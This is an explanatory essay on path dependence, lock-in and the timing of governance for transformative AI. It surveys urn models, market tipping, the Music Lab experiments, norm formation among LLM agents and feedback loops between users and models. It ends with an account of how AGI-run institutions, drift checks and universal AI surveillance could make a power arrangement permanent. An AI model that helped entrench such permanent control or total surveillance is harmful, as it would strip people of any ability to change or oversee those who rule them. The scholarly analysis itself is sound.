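# Path dependence and timing in the governance of transformative AI

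## What path dependence means and what is claimed about AI

A process is path dependent if different early events could have led to a different outcome. Political scientists use the idea to explain why similar countries ended up with different party systems or health services, and economists use it to explain why one technology drove out rivals that were no worse. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use it to argue that early choices about power, oversight and technology could set the long-run course of a world with very capable AI, and that it matters whether the institutions that govern such AI are created before or after it arrives.

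The same powerful AI system could arrive in two countries, only one of which already has an oversight body. That body has legal authority to examine the system, a budget the developer cannot influence and some years of experience in refusing approval. The developer has to satisfy its inspectors before selling the system to tax offices and police forces. By the time the other country's parliament takes up a bill to create such a body, the developer is richer than the ministry that would supervise it, employs most of the people who understand the technology, and supplies software that hospitals and courts use every day. Parliament may still pass the bill, but it now has to bargain with a company that the country cannot easily do without. Twenty years later, the two countries may differ in whether the government can refuse the developer or the developer can refuse the government. Or the second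 country may have caught up, leaving no visible sign of which country had inspectors first.

### History matters, and how much

Path dependence has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, it means only that earlier events affect later ones. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) gives the example of a group that has organised 40 per cent of its potential members, which is a decline if the share used to be 100 per cent and a success if it used to be 10. The weak sense doesn't imply that a path is hard to leave. An early event may even matter because it provokes a reaction in the opposite direction, as when a scandal over a lax regulator leads to a strict one.

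In the strong sense, several stable outcomes were possible and early events selected one of them. The political scientist Scott Page made the difference exact. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, described a process as a series of outcomes in which a function turns the history so far into the next outcome, or into a set of probabilities for it:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ(*h*ₜ)

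Here *h*ₜ is the history up to time *t*. The process is "outcome dependent" if earlier results, or simply how much time has passed, affect what happens next. It is "equilibrium dependent" if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on past outcomes, which requires more than one possible equilibrium. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. For example, opening a window at eleven changes the temperature of a heated room at noon, but by evening the thermostat has returned the room to the temperature it would have had anyway.

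Page added that people who say "history matters" usually mean the strong sense, but their evidence is often of the weak kind. This gap matters for AI. If a study found that an early AI law changed what companies did over the next five years, it would establish outcome dependence, but it would not show whether a country without the law would have reached the same arrangements ten years later.

### Increasing returns, lock-in and critical junctures

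The best-known source of strong path dependence is increasing returns, a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. Pierson, who reserved the term "path dependence" for such processes, adopted the economist Brian Arthur's list of four causes: large set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. All four could operate when a government buys AI. A government that has paid for one company's data centres has reason to keep using them. Its staff grow skilled with that company's tools, its agencies find it easier to exchange work on a common system, and outside suppliers back the system they expect to win.

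The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets seldom stay stuck in a fixable error, because whoever backs the better option stands to profit. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better political institution or raise venture capital to build one. Pierson also thought politics more prone to increasing returns than markets, because political rules bind everyone, office-holders have short time horizons, and those in power can use their authority to increase their advantage. The reply is persuasive for regulators and constitutions but weaker for AI products, where a rival with a better model can find investors.

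Page argued that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, because any constraint that makes one choice crowd out another (a fixed budget, limited space, limited time) can also make early choices matter. Proof of increasing returns in the AI industry would therefore not settle whether the industry's long-run shape could have been different.

Lock-in is an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes it from path dependence by degree, so that a past decision creates path dependence if it only makes an alternative harder to adopt, and lock-in if it puts the alternative out of reach. Lock-in can be good or bad, and a durable ban on secret police files would also qualify.

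A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and have unusually lasting effects. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) adds qualifications that people often overlook when they speak loosely of "a pivotal decade for AI". The period must be short relative to what it sets in motion, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later but hardly for one a year later. It must be critical for a particular institution, since upheaval in one may leave others untouched. It can also end without change. A parliament that seriously considers an AI regulator and then rejects it has still passed through a juncture, and historians who study only the cases that ended in reform will misjudge what led to it.

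### What counts as transformative AI

The claim concerns what is usually called transformative AI, a term Karnofsky (2016) introduced for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It means AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky listed several ways AI could qualify. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing some other epochal technology. It might perform, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Or surveillance or autonomous weapons might become the main driver of the transition. None of these strictly requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

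Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI sets a high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, drew a comparison from economic history in which neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine meets that bar on its own.

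Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to make "practically irreversible" change the core of the concept of transformative AI, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources of its day. This is awkward here because it makes lasting effects true by definition. Karnofsky's definition is based on the size of the change, so it leaves open whether the effects last. AI itself could also be permanent while the rules and owners of its first years prove temporary. No modern society could give up electricity, yet governments have nationalised, broken up and privatised the companies that supply it.

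### The claim in four steps

Versions of the claim appear in very different literatures. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that power struggles shape the paths along which institutions develop. It infers that early rules and patterns of deployment may have lasting effects on who benefits from AI and who bears its risks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) urges governments to assess large AI infrastructure before dependence on it becomes entrenched. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) argues that African governments that postpone AI governance will have fewer options later and may end up under rules that others wrote, a condition it calls "governance dependency".

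Each of these arguments joins together four propositions:

1. Openness: early on, more than one arrangement is feasible, and somebody is in a position to choose.
2. Persistence: the effects of the choice last, instead of washing out.
3. Order: the result depends on which came first, the capability or the institution that governs it, or on which of two institutions came first.
4. Power: the result includes who can command, refuse or remove whom, and goes beyond how well the technology works.

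Any one of them can fail while the others hold. Openness fails if military rivalry or the cost of computing would push every country into similar arrangements whatever its legislators preferred. It can also vary between countries. If African governments have as small a part in designing the rules for advanced AI as *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* reports, the present period may be wide open for the states that host the leading developers but nearly closed for most others.

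Two papers give reasons to doubt that early arrangements for governing AI will persist. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that societies have absorbed past discontinuities into new institutional frameworks, and that AI may follow electricity and computing if audits and incident reports continue to reduce harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology that forecasts of a steady slide into dependence on AI count only the feedback that speeds the slide and omit the strikes, movements and political conflicts that could reverse it. Neither argument shows that early arrangements will disappear, but both describe forces that would have to be weak, or be weakened by AI itself, for those arrangements to last.

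Page distinguished processes in which the order of past events matters from those in which only the collection of events matters, and called the latter "phat" dependence. Both imaginary countries end up with powerful AI and an inspectorate, so they converge if only the collection matters. They stay different only if whichever came first changed what the other could become. Whether an inspectorate can do that depends on whether institutions have some force of their own or only reflect the power relations beneath them. *Power and Convergent Institutional Change* (Traversa, 2026) restates this old dispute in political science. If an inspectorate only reflected the balance of power, it would become less able to constrain the developer as the developer grew, even if parliament had founded it early. An inspectorate that had its own legal authority and was used to being obeyed might keep the developer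 from outgrowing it.

An outcome can be strongly path dependent without changing who holds power. In Arthur's example, drivers on an island choose a side of the road at random until one side gets ahead and everyone adopts it. The convention lasts, but it gives no one power over anyone else. Capoccia and Kelemen pointed out that power did play a part in the real history, since Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794 and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. They argued that in politics influential people usually make the decisive early choices, and accident matters less than economists' models suggest. This is a reason to expect early AI arrangements to favour those who are powerful at the start, but it does not establish that the arrangements will keep them powerful.

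### The dilemma of control

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments find it hard to regulate a technology early, even if that is when choices are most open. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and users depend on the technology and control has become, in his words, "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complained that scholars cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that people can later correct, rather than guess the future and legislate for it. He also advised them to keep several technical options open and to be wary of systems that consist of a few very large, specialised and expensive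 units.

Technologies have since proved easier to control than the dilemma in its starkest form implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that regulators of air pollution typically started late and then caught up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them, but the pollutants were familiar and the remedies improved. Civil aviation became very safe, although nobody could calculate all its risks, because airlines and manufacturers built redundancy into equipment and training. In the early 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA while they assessed the danger.

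The article cautions that catching up works only where the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime. It also counts AI among the hard cases, technologies so broad and loosely defined that a rule covering the whole category will miss the many different risks within it. This is a judgement about the breadth of the category and not a finding about AI regulation in practice, but it gives some reason to doubt that regulation will catch up with AI as it did with car exhausts.

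The political theorist Langdon Winner, also writing in 1980, emphasized freedom, whereas Collingridge had emphasized knowledge. Winner wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces a technique; after that, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice in place. Winner cared about who gained from these choices. One of the cases was a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money, which suited large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, took Winner's sentence as the reason to study six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The study documents who testified while latitude was supposedly greatest, but a study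 of the hearings alone cannot show whether their testimony fixed any choices in place.

### Which evidence bears on which step

No single kind of evidence bears on all four propositions. Mathematical models and laboratory experiments bear on persistence. They can identify the conditions under which early accidents decide a long-run outcome, but they cannot establish that AI meets those conditions. Philosophical and political arguments about AGI address persistence and power in a world that nobody has yet observed. Historians can test persistence and order together where accident gave neighbouring regions different institutions, or the same ones in a different sequence, but always with technologies much weaker than transformative AI. Nuclear weapons allow a close look at order in one case, since international control came after the bomb. The record of AI itself, including the European Union's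 AI Act, bears mainly on openness, meaning which choices governments and companies still have and which are becoming hard to undo. Economic models of when to act mostly start from assumptions about persistence and reversibility, and are used to calculate how long a government should wait to learn more before it commits itself.

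## Models and experiments on how early advantages decide outcomes

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is the standard model of how an early accident can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The share of red balls fluctuates for a while and then settles, and before the first draw every final share is equally likely.

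Later draws leave the share unchanged on average, so the expected final share after a red first draw is also 2/3, which is 1/6 higher than before that draw. But blue still ends up in the majority one time in four.

A single draw has far less effect when the urn is fuller. One draw from an evenly divided urn of *N* balls moves the expected final share by 1/(2(*N* + 1)), which is 1/6 for two balls and about 1/2,000 for 1,000 balls. If the urn is still evenly divided at 1,000 balls, the final share will almost certainly lie within five percentage points of one half. Giving red the advantage it would have gained from one draw at the start would then require adding 500 red balls. People who say that AI governance is easier to shape early have something like this in mind.

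### An urn that forgets

If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, a red first draw leaves one red ball and two blue, which again moves the red share by 1/6, this time downwards. Blue is then more likely to be drawn next, which would add a red ball, and the share always settles at one half. The expected effect of the first draw on the share shrinks to 1/90 by the time the urn holds ten balls, and to about one in a million at 1,000 balls.

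In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) called this the Balancing Process and suggested thinking of the balls as market-based or bureaucratic institutions. If every new market institution rallies the people who prefer bureaucratic ones, the effect of early victories fades. In the terms of the previous section, both urns are outcome dependent, but only Pólya's is equilibrium dependent. The first draw changes the share by the same amount in both urns, so an observer would have to see how later draws respond to know whether the effect will last.

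Pólya's urn is a poor model for claims that the order of events matters. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and each sequence has a probability of 1/20. Early balls change the odds of later draws, but each ball drawn counts equally towards the final mix. Page therefore built another urn in which order does matter, because early choices keep adding balls of their colour and the first draw eventually accounts for about half of the urn. An early AI regulator would resemble that first draw if courts, training programmes and specialist agencies kept growing up around it. If it remained one body among many, it would be more like a ball in Pólya's urn.

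Permanent effects are hard to establish because of the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has a finite number of possible states, an unchanging rule for moving between them, and some route from any state to any other, however unlikely, then it has a single long-run distribution of outcomes, wherever it started. A claim that early AI arrangements will fix the future for good therefore implies that at least one of these conditions fails. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and some chance of returning afterwards, is not permanent by this test, although it lasts a century on average. Page acknowledged that convergence can be too slow for the prediction to mean much, and a century may be too slow for people living under such an arrangement.

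### When a market tips

Brian Arthur wanted to know whether well-informed people who choose technologies for good reasons, rather than blindly like draws from an urn, could still produce an accidental result. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) works through a model that became famous in its published form, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

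Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between A and B on arrival. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. An adopter's payoff from a technology increases by *g* if it is the one they naturally prefer, and by *r* for each person who has already adopted it.

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random. Once the lead exceeds *g*/*r*, the benefit of joining the larger group outweighs the taste for B, and everyone from then on chooses A. B wins in the same way if its lead grows large enough. Arthur called these two thresholds absorbing barriers, and a lead that moves at random is certain to reach one eventually.

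If a lead of ten adoptions tips the market, tipping takes 100 adoptions on average. If it takes a lead of 100, the average is 10,000, because the waiting time grows with the square of the lead. With the barrier at ten, the first person to choose A raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. Every later adoption also moves that chance up or down by five percentage points until the market tips, after which adoptions have no effect on it. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, influence declines from the first draw onwards. A government that delays in an urn-like process loses a little influence with each draw, while in Arthur's market it may lose none for years and then all of it at once, and it may not know how close the barrier is.

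A modest subsidy for B might have changed the result before the market tipped, but afterwards it would soon be too small. Each new adopter of A adds *r* to A's advantage, even for people who prefer B, so the subsidy needed to win them back keeps growing. Arthur concluded that the outcome could be inefficient, hard to change by ordinary taxes or subsidies, and impossible to predict from supply and demand.

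These conclusions depend on the assumptions, and changing them changes the result:

- If returns are constant, each group keeps to its own preference and the market divides evenly in the long run.
- If returns diminish, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, and the lead bounces back.
- If all adopters have the same taste, the first one's choice settles the market, but anyone who knew that taste could have predicted it.
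- If the benefits of wide adoption level off before they outweigh people's tastes, both technologies survive.

Arthur also assumed that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or give it away to build a lead. Economists have applied his reasoning to nuclear reactor designs, but commercial AI models violate this assumption. A developer that is behind can sell at a loss if investors expect the market to settle on one product. Ownership could help a better product recover from an unlucky start, or it could let the richest company buy the decisive lead. In the second case, the outcome would still depend on early events but would hardly be an accident.

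### The keyboard and its critics

The best-known example comes from the economist Paul David's 1985 paper, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Early typewriter makers arranged the keys partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought the machines their typists could use, and new typists learned whatever employers had. The layout survived long after jamming stopped being a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy tests in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur wrote the 1983 paper, still presents QWERTY as a layout that won despite being inefficient.

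Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the typing tests in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly controlled and pointed out that Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, had worked for the Navy as a time-and-motion expert. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY typists improved more. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak's layout, its survival shows that a standard can last, but not that typists were stuck with an inferior one.

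Liebowitz and Margolis later divided path dependence into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, history selected the outcome but nobody is worse off for it, as with which side of the road people drive on. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome, but they chose sensibly given what they knew at the time. In third-degree path dependence, the error was avoidable because a better outcome was feasible and people could have known it, but they still failed to reach it. Only the third degree counts as a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought convincing examples of it were very rare.

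QWERTY does not clearly pass their demanding test. But the test measures efficiency, while much of the concern about early AI arrangements is about power. The two imaginary countries of the previous section could use equally good AI systems at the same cost, even if only one government could refuse its developer. Economists would then find no waste in either country. The difference would count as first-degree path dependence if nobody lost by it, but citizens might care about it more than about slower typing.

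Page's point that early choices matter when they crowd out others applies to the keyboard too. If each purchase of a QWERTY machine made QWERTY more useful to others without making a rival layout less appealing, people who liked both would eventually buy both, and early sales of one would not affect long-run sales of the other. Early sales matter only because typists seldom want to learn two layouts, and because a layout with few users is less useful to learn. Early choices therefore matter less for a ministry that can run two AI suppliers side by side than for one whose budget, staff or security rules allow only one, even if both suppliers improve with use.

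Strong increasing returns can also make the outcome inevitable. Electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, and both technologies became cheaper and more convenient as they spread. But drivers could carry petrol in a can, while most Americans lived in the country, where few places had electricity. Page thought that petrol would win almost every time if history were rerun. An AI company may dominate its market because of an early accident or because of an advantage that would have prevailed from almost any starting point, and we can't tell which from its market share alone.

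### Parallel worlds

Unlike the history of the typewriter, a small market can be rerun in an experiment. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music library of 48 songs by bands that its visitors had never heard of. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of bands and songs. The software randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, and none could influence another.

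The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order, with the download counts beside them. The second version put them in a single column with the most popular at the top. Both times, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight social worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's share also varied more from world to world than between groups of people who chose independently. Both effects were stronger when the list ranked the songs.

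A song's quality, which the researchers measured by its popularity among participants who chose independently, limited this effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. The experiment shows that early choices can change outcomes even when the population and the options are the same, which a single history could not have shown. It is harder to say whether the differences would have lasted, because the experiment ran for a limited time.

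Salganik and Watts tested this directly in a 2008 follow-up. They let a ranking form and then inverted it in two new worlds, so that the most popular song took the download count and place of the least popular, the second took those of the 47th, and so on. The false ranking led visitors to download the weaker songs more than their quality warranted. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt found 20 pairs of swapped songs in which the inversion had put the weaker song ahead. In every pair, in both worlds, the better song gained ground before the experiment ended. Later visitors downloaded the song that had been moved from first place to last more often than the song that replaced it, 75 times to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

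Van de Rijt also reanalysed the original experiment, splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing both with the independent choosers' ranking. The later half matched that ranking more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first version of the experiment, the correlation rose from between 0.57 and 0.69 to between 0.73 and 0.81, about as high as random variation would allow. In the one remaining world the match worsened, and a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that was the favourite in every other world.

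Van de Rijt's explanation is that a false lead lasts only if the next people choose the inferior option at least as often as their predecessors did. Suppose that 15 per cent of people would choose it on their own, but by chance 95 per cent of the first arrivals do. If the next group gives equal weight to its own judgement and the crowd's, 55 per cent will choose it. Later arrivals then see a less lopsided crowd and follow it less, so the lead disappears even though people copy one another a good deal.

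To see how the process ends, van de Rijt had 5,068 people choose between options in seven pairs, including wallpapers, songs and imaginary election candidates. False counts gave the less popular option in each pair a lead of about 93 per cent. In all seven pairs, the lead disappeared and the option that people preferred when choosing independently won.

A further group, however, saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. Two of the seven inferior options, a candidate and an environmental proposal, then kept their lead. The false counts were the same as before, but most people never had the chance to choose the alternative. This makes van de Rijt's findings easier to reconcile with Arthur's. The songs did not become more useful as more people downloaded them, and nobody was worse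 off for liking an obscure one. Where popularity changes what an option is worth, or whether people can get it at all, an inferior option's early lead may never start to shrink. An early AI arrangement should therefore last longer if it makes the alternatives unavailable to officials than if they are merely imitating other countries.

### Conventions among language models

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI systems. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put copies of a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) into groups of 24. In each round, two copies each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

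Groups of agents built from each of four models settled on a single name, three of the four within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also did so. Some names won much more often than others, whereas one would expect chance to decide the winner among humans or in an idealised model of the game. This happened even when an agent that had not yet played showed no preference between the names. In one case, an agent chose the letter M 50.8 per cent of the time at the outset, which is indistinguishable from chance, but 56.3 per cent of the time by the third encounter. The bias arose from how the agents responded to particular mixtures of success and failure, so tests on isolated agents would have missed it.

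The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the rival name. Experiments with people have put the share needed to do this at around 25 per cent. Among language models it ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. The lowest figure came from groups of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention without any dissenters.

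That last result resembles the petrol engine more than the Pólya urn, because the group returned to the same name even after starting from unanimous agreement on another. Other groups kept whichever convention they began with unless enough dissenters appeared. Whether history mattered therefore depended on the model, and nobody could have predicted this from the rules of the game alone. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the agents were choosing letters with nothing else at stake, so the percentages are poor guides to how current agents would treat a norm such as obeying human instructions. The experiments do show that a small group that controls a few agents can sometimes change what all the others do.

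### Feedback between models and users

AI systems and their users could also lock each other into false beliefs. Developers train chatbots partly on what people write and prefer. People then learn from the chatbots, and what they write next becomes training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically, with users and one AI trying to estimate an unknown quantity.

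Each user makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to the AI. The AI combines the reports and sends the result back, and the users treat it as independent evidence. It isn't, because it contains their own earlier beliefs. They count the same evidence twice, become too confident and report that confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone. If *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, the group settles on a false belief whenever

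(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

where *N* − 1 is the number of users. The left-hand side measures how much confidence comes back from one trip around the loop. Below the threshold the echo dies away and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. Above it the echo grows faster than the evidence. With 100 users, it is enough for each side to give the other's belief slightly more than a tenth of its stated weight.

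Qiu and colleagues cautioned against concluding from this that lock-in is almost unavoidable for a chatbot with millions of users, since people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users. It assumes that users never realise the AI is repeating their own views, but a population that noticed could discount the AI's answers.

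In a simulation, 100 agents built from a small language model held opinions on contentious topics from an online debating forum, such as whether a falling population is good for the young. Over repeated rounds they consulted an "authority" whose only information was a summary of their own views. On all four topics, opinion narrowed and moved towards one extreme. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority. Van de Rijt's human subjects failed to lock in because they did not trust the crowd enough, so the outcome depends on how much people would trust such an authority, which the simulation did not test. People may, however, defer more readily to a chatbot than to a download count.

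Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in real use. They measured how varied users' moral, political and religious concepts were in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version, as one would expect if retraining fed users' opinions back to them. The evidence was weaker when the researchers followed individual heavy users. All six measures pointed downwards after a switch, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

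The researchers called this early evidence and could not say why the drops occurred. Even a well-established fall in variety would not demonstrate lock-in, because users might still be able to change their minds. For now, the mathematical argument is much stronger than the observations. It shows that trust and independent evidence are the quantities to measure, but not that present chatbots exceed the threshold.

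### From rules to institutions

In all this work the researchers knew the rule that linked one step to the next, usually because they had written it. They decided that a red draw would add a red ball, that a visitor would see the download counts, or that a match would earn 100 points. Nobody knows the rule for an AI regulator. An early success might bring it more staff, better information and a reputation that makes companies comply. The same success might persuade companies to finance its opponents at the next election. In the first case the regulator's position would develop like the mix of colours in Pólya's urn, and in the second like the mix in the balancing urn. Pierson gave reasons to expect increasing returns in politics, but those reasons do not establish how strong the returns are or whether they outweigh the reactions against them.

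Some models come closer to institutions. In *When Order Affects Performance*, Bednar and Page (2018) assumed that people carry habits from old institutions into new ones, so the same law can work differently depending on which laws came before it. In AI governance, officials who had spent years deferring to a developer might keep deferring after parliament gave them the power to refuse. Sequence would then matter in a way that Pólya's urn does not allow. But this is a model, and whether habits carry over so strongly in practice is a question for historians and for persistence studies, which link old institutions to differences between places today.

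In politics, unlike in the experiments, the players can also change the rules. The way the Music Lab website displayed songs did not depend on which song was leading, and the points that groups of language models received for a match did not depend on which name was ahead. A government or company with an early lead may be able to rewrite procurement law, restrict its rivals' access to computing power or decide who sits on the body that supervises it. It could then make its lead last even if the original rules would have eroded it. Its opponents can also change the rules to end a lead that the original rules would have preserved.

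## The argument that AGI could make early arrangements permanent

A government that rewrites the rules in its own favour still needs officials and soldiers to enforce them. Those people grow old, change their minds and sometimes switch sides, and their successors may want something else. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove this dependence on people. If AI could do every human task, it could run a whole institution, which might pursue its founders' aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

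Finnveden and colleagues argued that with AGI, people could preserve detailed values without loss and build institutions that faithfully pursue them. If the countries that hold most economic and military strength founded such an institution together and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. This is a claim about what would be feasible, not what is likely, and they discussed only briefly whether anyone would want this. They did not assume AI much smarter than humans, and they acknowledged that the necessary techniques might take some time to develop after AGI arrived.

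### Their definition of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues also defined lock-in as a sharp fall in the number of long-run outcomes that remain likely, as judged by an extremely well-informed observer. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict chance events such as the weather.

The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. If an all-powerful ruler could change a law but almost certainly never will, the law is locked in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but Ord's leaves the case unclear. Finnveden and colleagues conceded that their definition treats a rash decision and the settled view of a thoughtful society alike.

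An institution can also be stable against some kinds of change and open to others. For example, a constitution might be impossible to overthrow by force, while voters could still amend it. The methods that would preserve a dictatorship could therefore also preserve a democracy.

### How an institution could outlast its founders

The founders of a state might want to keep its constitution forever, including a clause that nobody may be president for more than eight years. Writing preserves their words, but nobody can ask them new questions after they die, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. With AGI, the founders could also store a mind to answer such questions, such as a simulation of a human brain or an AI that had discussed the constitution with them at length. If a president who had served eight years made a digital copy of themselves,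 officials could ask the stored mind whether the copy may stand for election.

Digital storage could keep that mind unchanged. If each copy of a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given place, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. The errors would not be independent if one earthquake could destroy every copy, so the founders would keep copies on several continents and replace any they lost.

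They would also need AI systems that are "aligned" with the constitution, meaning that the systems competently pursue its aims and that any failures are accidents rather than attempts to undermine it. Such systems could serve as soldiers, police officers and power-station engineers, so a plotter could no longer take over the state by winning over its army.

Error correction protects a file from damage, but it does not stop an AI from changing its mind. An AI that works in the world has to learn. If its values are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans, learning might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues proposed several checks against such drift:

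- Resets: the institution returns its systems to a tested state as often as their work allows. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced systems supervise and retest the one that does it.
- Copies of the original: for a new or important decision, officials start the stored mind afresh and tell it only what it needs to know. Since the briefing could sway the verdict, they start many copies, present the evidence in different orders and let the copies discuss it.
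- Majority votes: many systems with slightly different histories judge a question independently, which cancels out random drift.

Majority votes among copies of one mind have the same weakness here as in storage, because an argument that misleads one copy may mislead them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution treat persistent disagreement between fresh and experienced copies as a warning. It could then choose a safe but inferior option and keep its systems away from the argument that caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. Such restrictions would suit a ruler who doesn't mind stagnation better than a society that wants to keep learning, so the method would preserve some values better than others.

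Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cited Ord's estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, and machines with nuclear power or stored energy could run without it.

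An institution that already dominated the world could deal with human enemies by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware that may match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person. If prices fell by a factor of six to 300 per decade, as they have in the past, the cost after ten years would be between $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues expected much lighter surveillance to be enough, provided it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Their main doubts were about hackers, who might do more damage in a centralised world, and alien civilisations.

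In "AGI and Lock-in", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered the arguments about storage and defence solid. They were less certain that AI systems would stay loyal. They knew of no convincing objection, but they could not rule out every source of drift. They were most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by standing still.

### From feasible to likely

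The philosopher William MacAskill considered how likely early arrangements are to become permanent in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He granted that history has changed constantly, but argued that the change could still end, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This could happen because people gain more control over the future, because fewer things disrupt their plans, or both.

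An AGI-enforced constitution would give its founders more control. MacAskill compared it to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Even without a world government, one country could adopt such a constitution, or two countries could have their military AI enforce a treaty between them if each could verify how the other's systems worked. This might solve a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because whoever makes it will later have the power and the motive to break it.

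Immortality would let the same people stay in charge. MacAskill imagined Stalin in the 1950s with digital copies of himself in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the police and army. Long life alone might do much less. Finnveden and colleagues mentioned an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age. Coups, wars and revolts would still bring them down, so immortality matters mostly in combination with AI that protects them from such threats.

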